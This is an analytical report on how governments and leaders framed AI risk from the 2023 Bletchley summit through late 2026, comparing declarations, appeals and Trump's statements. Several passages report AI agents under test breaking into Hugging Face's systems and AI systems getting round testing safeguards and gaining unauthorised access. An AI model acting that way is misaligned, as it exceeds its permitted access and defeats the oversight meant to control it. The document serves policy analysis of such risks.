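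The Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists six priorities: access to AI and the narrowing of digital divides, trustworthy AI, innovation without excessive market concentration, work, sustainability, and international cooperation. The practical results included a platform for "public interest" AI, a group of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and an observatory, run with the International Energy Agency, to study its energy use.

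The signatories turned to safety near the end of the statement, saying that the benefits of AI depended on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there. Elsewhere they asked for a "global reflection" on a list of issues that included safety, gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection.

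The Paris signatories used the word "risks" once, in the phrase "the risks of AI to information integrity", meaning disinformation. They did not mention weapons, loss of control or catastrophe. The ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on danger thresholds ready for France, but the Paris signatories did not mention any. They also did not mention the *International AI Safety Report*, although governments had commissioned it at Bletchley and the report was ready in time for Paris.

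China, India, Japan and all 27 EU member states signed, but the United States and Britain did not. The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* later reported 64 signatories.

Vance's speech is the best available explanation for the American refusal to sign. The signatories endorsed "international governance" and renewed a promise to start a global dialogue and a scientific panel on AI through the UN. The statement wasn't binding, but an administration that complained about "onerous international rules" had little reason to sign it.

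Britain's refusal was stranger, because it had started the series of summits. The government cited the "national interest", according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. A spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. If so, Britain refused partly because the text included too little about serious danger, which is nearly the opposite of Vance's complaint.

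The criticism was accurate, since the text has no passage on weapons, but it may not have been Starmer's only reason for not signing. He also had to work with a new US president who disliked this sort of agreement, and a year later he endorsed a declaration even weaker on the same questions.

### New Delhi: welfare for all

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, from 16 to 20 February 2026. The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), opens with a Sanskrit motto that means "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Its sections follow seven "chakras", or pillars, including skills, science and energy efficiency. India's priorities are easy to see in the text the other countries accepted. The first substantive section is about "Democratizing AI Resources", and Modi had told the leaders in Paris that "we must democratise technology".

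The signatories of the New Delhi Declaration wanted AI that every country could afford, and data, tools and training that they could share. They treated unequal access as the problem but blamed no one for it. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that many participants had hoped for a way for middle powers to stop a handful of American and Chinese companies from keeping most of the benefits. The signatories did not mention those companies, and Washington and Beijing would hardly have agreed if they had.

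The declaration never uses the word "risk". Its passage closest to catastrophic risk is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The signatories noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that "enable innovation". They also recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks. Aletihad (2026) called this "a cautious tone", but the wording was vaguer than that suggests, because the signatories never said what might be insecure or who might be harmed.

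The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that officials circulated to member states on 10 February, contains the same passage word for word. Officials had therefore settled the wording more than a week before the leaders gathered. It did not result from a late argument among the leaders, and it is weak evidence of what any of them believed.

The day before the declaration came out, Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States then endorsed the declaration, which was compatible with his statement. The word "governance" does not appear in the declaration, and the signatories described the charters, platforms and principles as "voluntary" ten times and promised to respect national sovereignty. In Paris, by contrast, the signatories had supported a UN dialogue on governance by name.

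India delayed publication by a day to gain more signatures, and the number kept rising. Fortune reported 88 countries and international organisations. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 89, and the foreign ministry's list adds Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala to make 92. Those 92 are 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the declaration, as did Iran and Israel, which suggests that it has few practical consequences.

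### Four declarations compared

The table compares the texts governments agreed at each summit. For Seoul, it uses the leaders' declaration. The counts cover the official English texts, excluding titles, annexes and lists of signatories. They include headings, names such as "AI Safety Summit" and compounds such as "pro-innovation", but not related words such as "safe", "innovative" or "inclusivity". Lengths are rounded to the nearest hundred words. The figures for Bletchley and Seoul are approximate.

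| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 1,100 | 600 | 800 | 900 |
| Endorsers | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |
| "Safety" | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| "Catastrophic" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Control" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Innovation" | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
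| "Inclusive" | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

"Safety" fell from twelve uses to none across the summit declarations, but the decline began only in Paris. The Seoul declaration was about half as long as Bletchley's and used the word slightly more often for its length. "Catastrophic" and "control" had already disappeared in Seoul, so for a while leaders talked about safety without saying what people needed to be safe from. Vance and Trump cannot have caused that change, because Biden and Sunak were still in office.

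The last row shows that word counts can mislead. The New Delhi signatories never used the word "inclusive", although their main subject was sharing AI with poorer countries and Fortune described their principles as "inclusive". The Seoul count is low partly because the leaders there preferred "inclusivity". Counting "security" instead of "safety" would also have raised New Delhi's total from zero to two, but the passage would be no more specific.

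A declaration's wording also depends on the host, the format and the number of signatories. Britain invited countries to a summit on safety, France to one on action and India to one on impact, and each host would naturally propose a text on its chosen subject. In Seoul, the leaders left severe risks to a separate statement by their ministers, which the table excludes. More signatories usually means vaguer language, because any government can object to a phrase.

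The host's choice of subject probably affected the wording more than the number of countries did. The United States, China and 26 other countries accepted "catastrophic" at Bletchley, while the ten like-minded governments in Seoul left it out, even though they should have found agreement easier.

### Lost interest, or delegation?

The simplest interpretation is that leaders lost interest in catastrophic risk. Starmer barely mentioned it in January, Macron told investors to hurry, and Vance told the summit that safety was the wrong subject. The main declarations grew less specific even as the models became more capable. On this view, the alarm of 2023 soon faded, as no catastrophe followed and governments saw how much money was at stake.

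Another interpretation is that specialists took over the work on catastrophic risk, so leaders no longer needed to talk about it. Governments often handle dangers this way, as when a prime minister may give one speech about pandemics, fund a laboratory and leave the details to scientists. In Seoul, leaders agreed on a network of safety institutes that would share information about models' capabilities and risks, according to the UK government. In January 2025, Starmer said that Britain would soon lead the "first ever global AI safety test" with international partners. Bengio's team produced a full report before each of the Paris and New Delhi summits, and the 2026 edition covers misuse and loss of control in detail.

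Britain fits this second account quite well. Its ministers renamed the institute but kept it studying the risks of weapons and cyberattacks, and they cited Bengio's report to Parliament. The United States fits badly, because Vance said that worrying about safety was no way to win and urged other governments to share his optimism, rather than saying that experts had the problem in hand.

The declarations also suggest that delegation to experts is not a complete explanation. Leaders who hand a problem to experts normally respond to the findings, if only by thanking them. The Paris signatories thanked the earlier summits but not the scientists, and the New Delhi signatories took note of a workforce playbook and an infrastructure playbook without mentioning the *International AI Safety Report*. Diplomacy may partly explain these omissions, since a government that disliked a reference could have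 refused to sign, though the United States did not sign the Paris declaration anyway.

Even sincere delegation to experts has limits. An institute can find that a model helps people make a biological weapon, but without a law it cannot stop a company from releasing the model. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, assesses evidence for governments but does not choose their policies. Only politicians can impose a limit or negotiate one with another country, and they would have to justify it to voters. Starmer had promised to test first and regulate later, and by February 2026 leaders had endorsed two declarations in a row without saying what test result would make them act.

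## Why did leaders warn of losing control in 2026?

Governments agreed to the New Delhi Declaration, which did not use the word "risk". Seven months later, leaders of about twenty countries put "control" in the title of a joint appeal that asked for mandatory testing of frontier models. In between, the heads of the largest AI companies had asked governments for rules, and AI systems had attacked a real company.

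### From Evian to New York

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, in June 2026 and heard from the heads of AI companies. On 17 June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). The heads of the same three companies had signed the extinction statement in 2023, but that statement proposed no remedy.

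That summer, OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) when the agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for the industry (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 15 September 2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wanted to model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Company heads had also begun to speak in favour of *pacing*, or deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safeguards can keep up.

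The UN General Assembly's annual week of speeches began six days later. On Monday 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and cited the attack on Hugging Face. Ursula von der Leyen had asked for such a panel in 2023, before there was any such event to assess. Also on Monday, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Alexander Stubb of Finland launched their appeal. On Tuesday, António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address, Emmanuel Macron and Stubb pressed for stronger controls, and Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. This account comes from *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and has its own demands to promote.

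Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) said AI had become a major topic of the week because of warnings from company insiders and incidents of the technology escaping human control. Støre and Stubb gave the same two reasons.

### The evidence in the Call

Støre wanted people to "get better control" of AI, according to the Norwegian headline of *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026). In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the signatories wrote that "recently we have seen" capable AI systems get round testing safeguards, exploit vulnerabilities and gain unauthorised access to real-world systems. They added that leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks.

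The experts' warning was the same kind of evidence as the extinction statement, which Rishi Sunak and von der Leyen quoted in 2023, but the incidents were new. A leader who cites a prediction asks the public to trust the people who made it, and other experts may disagree. An event is stronger evidence because investigators can establish what happened, and it is much harder to dismiss as science fiction.

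The Call does not name OpenAI or Hugging Face. Its description closely fits the attack, though it refers to "systems" in the plural, so the signatories may also have had other cases in mind. Governments that wanted good relations with the companies probably found the text easier to sign without the names. But a sceptical reader cannot tell from the Call which events to look up.

An unauthorised break-in during a test is good evidence that AI systems can act against human intentions. It is much weaker evidence that people cannot stop them, because Hugging Face was still in business that September and its chief executive was in New York to discuss the break-in. Aguirre nevertheless wrote that the companies "have already lost control of their products". The signatories more carefully described what AI systems had done and then said that AI "must remain" under human control, which implies that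 it still was.

The signatories also described the possible harm cautiously. They wrote only of "serious risks to safety and security", and the words "extinction", "existential", "catastrophic" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the Call. At Bletchley, governments had used "catastrophic" when writing about systems that had not yet caused a catastrophe.

### Three requests

The signatories addressed a different group in each of their requests:

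1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
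3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The first request, for "mandatory" testing, is addressed to companies. A company can promise to test its own models, but only a government can make testing mandatory for a company that does not want it. The news agency AFP, in The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), reported that leaders had urged "binding safety measures". That is a natural reading of "mandatory", but none of the signatories promised laws or any other binding measures.

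Testing before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either, because OpenAI was already testing the agents when they carried it out. Preventing a repeat would require rules about how companies run their tests, including how well they isolate a model from the internet. Aguirre proposed requiring companies to obtain one licence before they develop a system and another before they release it.

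The independent evaluators would be a bigger change than the tests, because companies had given Sunak's institute access only voluntarily. The signatories wanted evaluators to have "sufficient access". That would be hard to reconcile with a purely self-regulatory body, like the one OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning, unless outsiders did the checking. The signatories did not say how much access would be sufficient, or who would decide when a company refused it.

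The second request fits the evidence best. Governments can learn only from the incidents they hear about, and a company whose model has misbehaved has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Aviation became safer partly because airlines and pilots report near misses as well as crashes. Without a definition of "serious", though, each company could decide which incidents to report. The part about every region also matters in practice, because a government in Nairobi that wants to know whether a model is safe must currently rely on the model's maker or on a foreign institute.

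The third request is the most ambitious and the least definite. It asks UN members only to "explore" the institution, though the signatories were fairly specific about its functions. The most unusual function would be to convene states when a model crosses a threshold. Ministers in Seoul had planned in 2024 to work on thresholds, but the later Paris and New Delhi declarations did not mention them. The institution would have no power to halt training, and the states at the meeting would have to agree on what to do while development continued.

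Verification would depend on countries that had not signed, because the strongest models come from American companies, followed by Chinese ones. Inspectors who could visit only signatories such as Norway and Kenya would find little to verify. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, a report in the Washington Examiner, pointed out that the United States was absent and that the proposed institution resembled one suggested by Anthropic. The resemblance does not show who influenced whom, but it gives some support to critics who suspect that large AI companies write their own rules. However, an institution able to verify safety claims would constrain Anthropic too.

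None of the three requests is to slow AI down, even though the executives whose warning the signatories cited were worried about the pace of development. The signatories also did not mention *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI with little or no human involvement. Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, responded to the Call a week later by asking for pressure on companies to limit it.

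### Counting the signatories

The 22 people on the first list represent 20 countries and the European Commission. Three of them are foreign ministers, so the Call had the personal support of 18 national leaders from 17 countries, plus von der Leyen.

Stanciuc gave the number of countries as 21 on 22 September, and Aguirre gave it as 22 two days later. Both may have been right at the time, because the Call was open to new endorsements. But the first list has 22 names, or 21 without von der Leyen's, so either figure could be a count of names rather than countries.

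Støre and Stubb seem to have begun with their neighbours. Denmark, Iceland, Estonia and Latvia all signed, though Sweden and Lithuania did not. Signatories from outside the region included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Moldova and South Africa. None of the companies that had called for a coalition in June was based in a signatory's country. The companies had wanted the United States to lead, but the leaders formed their coalition without it.

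China was also absent at the launch, as were Britain, France, India and Japan. None of the last four appears to have signed since. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence in its headline.

France and Britain are the hardest to explain, because neither leader disagreed with the message. Macron asked for stronger controls at the UN the day after the launch. Andy Burnham said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI when Britain took over the G20 presidency. Each may have preferred to lead his own initiative, and Burnham may have thought that a broker should not join one side before the talks began. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

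All six absent powers and ten of the Call's 20 countries had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, as the list in Computer Weekly shows.

| | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Call for Control, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries at launch | 28 | 20 |
| United States and China | Both agreed | Both absent |
| Worst harm named | "serious, even catastrophic" | "serious risks" |
| Evidence for loss of control | What models might become able to do | What AI systems had recently done, and experts' warnings |
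| Testing | Encouraged | "mandatory" |
| New institution | None | One to "explore" |

The 2026 signatories named a milder harm, but they had better evidence and proposed a more specific remedy. They also had less power to carry it out, perhaps partly because they asked for more. The United States and China had agreed at Bletchley to study a danger together, which is much easier than accepting an institution that might inspect their companies.

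### The Security Council and the Paris Call

On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. The Council therefore heard from both the company that had been testing the agents and the company the agents had attacked. According to Aguirre, the three executives asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. All three requests overlap with what Støre, Stubb and the others had asked for two days earlier, so the leaders and the executives agreed on at least part of the remedy.

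On 9 November, Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They said they were building on earlier work, including the Security Council meeting, the session at Evian and the September Call. Macron said AI was moving very fast and that people had already seen that it posed "real risks to our collective security". His priorities were independent public evaluation of the most advanced models, shared alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reproduced his statement.

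France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed. All except France had supported the September Call. The other signatories were ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, and four civil society organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The United States, China, Britain, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

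*Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) is plainer than the September Call about what might go wrong. The signatories named misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as risks from growing autonomy or from models whose goals differ from people's, "including loss of control". This was plainer than the wording governments had accepted at Bletchley. At Macron's summit in February 2025, they had mentioned neither kind of risk.

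The signatories promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, so that people can compare them, and to set up a public collection of tests and tools. This would be useful even to governments that did not take part, because a regulator in Jakarta or Brasília could see how a model had performed without negotiating access to it.

Their promise to obey safety rules is weaker, because it requires little of companies in countries without demanding standards. They committed themselves to "strict compliance" with standards that "competent national authorities" had set or recognised. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the most important authority is the US government, which had not signed.

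The companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, according to Stanciuc. Some participants at Bletchley had suggested an off-switch, and companies had now signed a document that included one. But the signatories did not agree on a level of risk at which a company should use it. The French safety group CeSIA said that the Paris Call lacked teeth.

Even the official copies differ slightly. In the Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories stress the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian copy omits verification from the list. In September, leaders had wanted to explore an institution with three functions, including verification, so a researcher who relied on the Canadian copy could wrongly conclude that they had dropped the idea.

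Macron still framed AI as an international competition. On 3 December he urged Europe to invest faster in AI to keep up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). He had made that argument since 2018. A leader can want both safer models and more French ones without contradiction, but he would have to explain what Europe should do if safety required everyone to slow down.

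### Carney in Shenzhen

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had signed both appeals. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, on 18 November, he called the lack of global governance of AI an "enormous risk". He cited dangers to the economy, biological security, democracy and human dignity, according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026).

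Biological security belongs to the misuse frame, and the other three are closer to present harms. Loss of control is not on the list, although Carney had signed a warning about it nine days earlier. He may have chosen dangers that governments in the region already worried about, or he may have considered control part of governance in general. In his warning, he blamed the absence of common rules, while Støre and Stubb blamed the speed of development in theirs.

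Macron wanted companies to make promises alongside governments, while Carney was talking to other governments, including China, which had signed neither appeal. Carney had met Xi Jinping the day before his speech. According to *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (EconoTimes, 2026), the Canadian account of the meeting recorded an agreement to strengthen cooperation, but no mechanism or timetable. In the speech, Carney proposed methods for monitoring AI and a way to share lessons from incidents.

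The September Call, the company heads' requests to the Security Council, the Paris Call and Carney's speech all include sharing lessons from incidents. This is probably the easiest remedy for everyone to accept, because a state can want to know what went wrong in another's laboratories without agreeing on how likely extinction is or letting inspectors into its own.

### Burnham and the tipping point

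On 30 November, Burnham gave his warning to the House of Commons Liaison Committee, which questions the prime minister. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier and asked what they were seeing in their own research. He also had a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which he asked the institute to publish.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that AI companies were "now using AI to build their next models" and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They had "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes these passages. The institute also said that current methods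 had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Only the first of these statements describes something that had already happened. Companies were using AI to build AI, but people still directed the work. The fear is about a later stage, in which each model designs a better one and each step may take less time than the last. People currently test a model before they build on it. If new models arrived faster than people could test them, people would be relying on systems that nobody had examined.

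Burnham told the committee that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". He described a point where AI could improve itself "in ways that we can't fully understand or guarantee we could control". In one answer he went further than his office's statement, saying "we're at the tipping point" where AI could become a technology that causes significant harm. The ABC News headline therefore matched what he said.

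The institute's letter does not support such confidence about the timing. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If so, Burnham could not know whether the world was at the tipping point, near it or years away. That is also a reason to act early, since a government that waits for proof may get it too late. The argument is uncomfortable, though, because no period of calm would show that the danger had passed. Unlike Sunak in 2023, Burnham did not describe the danger as unlikely.

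Burnham also told MPs that a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, was "enabled using AI tools". The authorities did not yet know who was responsible. The attack made AI risk more immediate for people waiting for a payment, but it was evidence of misuse rather than loss of control. Somebody had apparently used AI to do what they intended, and an AI system that always obeyed its user would have helped them just as much.

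His remedy covered both dangers. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he wanted international agreement on four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public hear about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI is a force for good, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

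The second and third are close to the requests in the September Call. The first differs because it describes a result without a way to achieve it. Burnham's own scientists had just told him that they had no reliable evidence that current techniques would work on much stronger systems. Together, the guardrail and the letter imply that companies should not build such systems until someone finds better techniques. Burnham did not draw that conclusion, but he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation.

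The British prime minister offered other countries the expertise of Britain's institute rather than asking for a new international institution. This would be quicker than founding a UN body but would leave one government in charge of the testing. Twenty-two months earlier, his predecessor Keir Starmer had said that the "far bigger risk" was being left behind.

Burnham plans to make AI the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to have the members sign a "Manchester compact" at a summit that November. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, for the London think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the United States and China on board. The G20 includes both, which gives it an advantage over the group that Støre and Stubb assembled but also gives both governments a chance to weaken the text. At New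 Delhi, the United States had endorsed a declaration in which every commitment that might have worried it was voluntary.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, which Trump will host in Miami.

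## How does Donald Trump describe the danger?

Trump, who will host the Miami meeting, is the best-known opponent of international control over AI, but he has sounded frightened of the technology. As a candidate in February 2024, he said it was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". In September 2026, he called fears that it could destroy humanity a hoax. His remedy changed much less than his account of the danger: he nearly always wanted the United States to be ahead.

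| Date | Occasion | Danger he stressed | What he wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2019 | Order on American AI leadership | Rivals acquiring American technology | Research, training, fewer barriers |
| February 2024 | Fox Business interview | Deepfakes | Fast action of some kind |
| June 2024 | Logan Paul's podcast | A fake video that starts a nuclear war | A lead over China |
| 23 January 2025 | Order replacing Joe Biden's policy | Rules that hold companies back, and ideological bias | "Dominance" |
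| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan speech | Losing the race | Data centres and lighter rules |
| 23 September 2025 | UN General Assembly | Biological weapons | AI to verify the ban on them |
| 14 September 2026 | Social media posts | A "conspiracy" that helps China | A "strong and smart" president |
| 22 September 2026 | UN General Assembly | A "globalist scheme" | Growth, watched by the Justice Department |

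### From "leadership" to "dominance"

In his order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2019), Trump called continued American leadership "of paramount importance" to the country's economy and security. He described the danger as attempts by "strategic competitors and adversarial nations" to acquire American technology. He also told agencies to protect privacy and civil liberties, make safe testing easier and help develop international standards. Emmanuel Macron had also framed AI in terms of both competition and present harms a year earlier.

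Trump was more alarmed as a candidate. In the Fox Business interview, he called AI "so scary" and said there was "no real solution" to it. As evidence, he cited a fake video of himself endorsing a product. The Washington Times (2024) left his "maybe" out of its opening sentence, which made his ranking of the danger sound firmer than it was.

That June he told Paul, a YouTuber, how such a video could cause a catastrophe. It might show an American president announcing that thirteen nuclear missiles were about to land, and a rival might fire back before anyone had checked. Trump said he had asked Elon Musk whether the rival could tell that the video was fake, and that Musk had replied, "there is no way". TIME's *Trump Worries AI Deepfakes Could Trigger Nuclear War* (2024) treated the fear as credible, citing a Pakistani minister who threatened Israel with nuclear weapons in 2016 after believing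 a fake news story.

This danger is misuse, because someone makes the video to deceive. An obvious remedy would be a reliable way for governments to check each other's messages. Trump instead stressed that "we have to take the lead over China", which would not help the foreign leader watching the video. He also said that "super geniuses" in San Francisco had helped him understand AI and given his campaign $12 million. The donors may have influenced him, or they may have liked what he already thought.

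On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required companies to report safety-test results for their most powerful models to the government. He signed a replacement three days later. In 2019 he had promised to "sustain and enhance" America's "leadership position" in AI, and in 2025 he promised to sustain and enhance its "global AI dominance". The replacement left out the 2019 passages on privacy and civil liberties. He wanted AI free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", whereas Theresa May had worried about algorithms that inherit their developers' prejudices.

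In July 2025 Trump launched his AI Action Plan with a speech in which he said America had started the AI race and was going to win it. He compared AI to a newborn baby, said foolish rules must not stop it from growing, and asked for one national standard instead of fifty state ones. In the written plan, his administration expressed more concern and accepted the misuse frame, which was absent from the speech. His officials wrote that the most powerful systems might soon pose new risks to national security, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and recommended that the government test models for these risks.

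### AI as an inspector

Trump himself raised biological weapons at the UN that September. According to the Lokmat Times, he said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1970s treaty that bans such weapons but has no inspection system. He blamed the Covid pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas". He said the United States would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" to check that countries were obeying the ban.

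He did not explain how the system would work. Verification is difficult because a laboratory that makes vaccines has much of the equipment needed to make weapons, so software would have to find suspicious patterns in purchases, shipments or research. He sounded unsure himself, saying "Let's see how good it is" and adding that AI could be "one of the great things ever" but could also be dangerous, as The Signal's *Trump warns against globalist agendas in UN address* (2025) reported. In the same part of the speech, he spoke of weapons so powerful that, if anyone used them, "the world literally might come to an end". He attributed that danger to the weapons and presented AI mainly as part of the solution.

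Trump also hoped that the UN would "play a constructive role". The same week, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected shared governance of AI and said the way forward lay in "the independence and sovereignty of nations", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. The two positions are compatible, because a government can offer the world an AI tool without letting the world regulate the companies that make it. Kratsios's position was already American policy a year before Jonas Gahr Støre and Alexander Stubb launched their Call, so Trump did not adopt it in response.

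### "The only control"

By September 2026, people in the AI industry were warning about its dangers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might kill everyone by 2030, as Rozen and Slattery (2026) reported in *Trump says US Justice Department could rein in AI companies if needed*. Geoffrey Hinton told US senators that Congress had about a year to act. On the weekend of 12–13 September, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk warned that AI was becoming too powerful for people to understand and monitor.

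Trump answered on 14 September with a post on his social network, Truth Social. He wrote that the only control or "guardrails" AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that America already had one. He accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and said his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing bad things. Scribner (2026) noted in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* that Trump did not say which things.

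That afternoon he went further and called fears of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX". The quotation appears in a comment on Corky's (2026) *Trump Says He Is the Only Guardrail Needed for AI*, a discussion thread on the website Drudge Retort. *Trump Says AI Doesn't Need More Guardrails* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that he also asked why company heads wanted rules that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". J. D. Vance had offered an answer in Paris in 2025, when he said that large companies may seek safety rules because the rules protect them from competitors. The two complaints are hard to reconcile, because rules are unlikely to both ruin the leading companies and entrench them.

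### The UN speech of September 2026

Eight days later, Trump addressed the General Assembly. The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) listed AI, Iran, Ukraine, drug cartels and the International Criminal Court among nine subjects in his 37-minute speech. He turned to AI after about half an hour and gave it less than a tenth of the 5,230 words that Roll Call's *Factbase Transcripts* counted.

The exact wording of Trump's remarks to the UN is slightly uncertain. Stan (2026), in *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'*, found no official transcript that day and noticed that news outlets' versions differed. The technology news site Slashdot, which linked to the video, gives the fullest account of the AI passage in *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

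Trump began by saying that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He had used similar language in the same hall a year earlier, when he wanted the world to reject the "entire globalist concept" of asking rich countries to "inflict pain on themselves", as Barry reported in *Trump Calls Globalism a "Failed Experiment" in U.N. Address*. In the later speech, he did not name the Call or discuss its requests for testing and incident reports.

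He then announced that US documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because, he said, "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He had made the same complaint fourteen months earlier, in his Action Plan speech. Kovac (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* that days before the UN speech, Trump had asked his followers to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence, but he picked none of them.

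Nick Bostrom and Hinton already used "superintelligence" for the kind of machine they feared, one that outdoes people at nearly everything. If officials use the word for every chatbot and spam filter, they will need another word for such a machine, and a warning about superintelligence will sound like a warning about software in general. There is no evidence that Trump intended this. His stated reason was marketing, and his 2019 order had defined artificial intelligence circularly, as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI". The new name could also work against him, since "super intelligence" sounds more powerful than the old one and may frighten people more.

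While explaining the new name, Trump said that AI was amazing, "but we have to be careful". The remark is ambiguous on its own, because he immediately returned to the word "artificial" and may have been talking about language. He was clearer a few minutes later, when he promised to be "very careful" and said this was why the country had a Justice Department. He also acknowledged that "every major new technology brings challenges". These are real concessions, but he never said what people should be careful of.

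Trump's remedy was confusing. He said law enforcement would "rein things in if we have to do that", then immediately said the government would encourage super intelligence, "not rein it in". Rozen and Slattery emphasised the threat to act, while Stan emphasised the promise to hold back, and both accounts are accurate.

Trump also joked about robots attacking people, as Boris Johnson had in 2019. But Johnson treated the fear as a superstition, which people can hold sincerely, while Trump treated it as a hoax, which requires somebody to be lying. He said the warnings came from the "same group of people" who, he said, had invented scandals about him and exaggerated climate change. This gave his audience a reason to distrust the people giving the warnings, and he hardly discussed the warnings themselves.

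### The argument for winning first

Trump asserts his case more than he develops it, but a serious argument supports it. AI may determine which country has the strongest economy and armed forces. Because companies now use AI to build AI, a small lead could grow until no rival could catch up. The United States can restrain its own companies but not China's, and a treaty would bind only the side that complied. Experts have often predicted disasters that never came, and a government that obeyed every warning would have given up enormous benefits. Hacking, fraud and making biological weapons are already crimes. On this view, the safest realistic course is for a democracy to take the lead in AI first and prosecute anyone who uses it to do harm.

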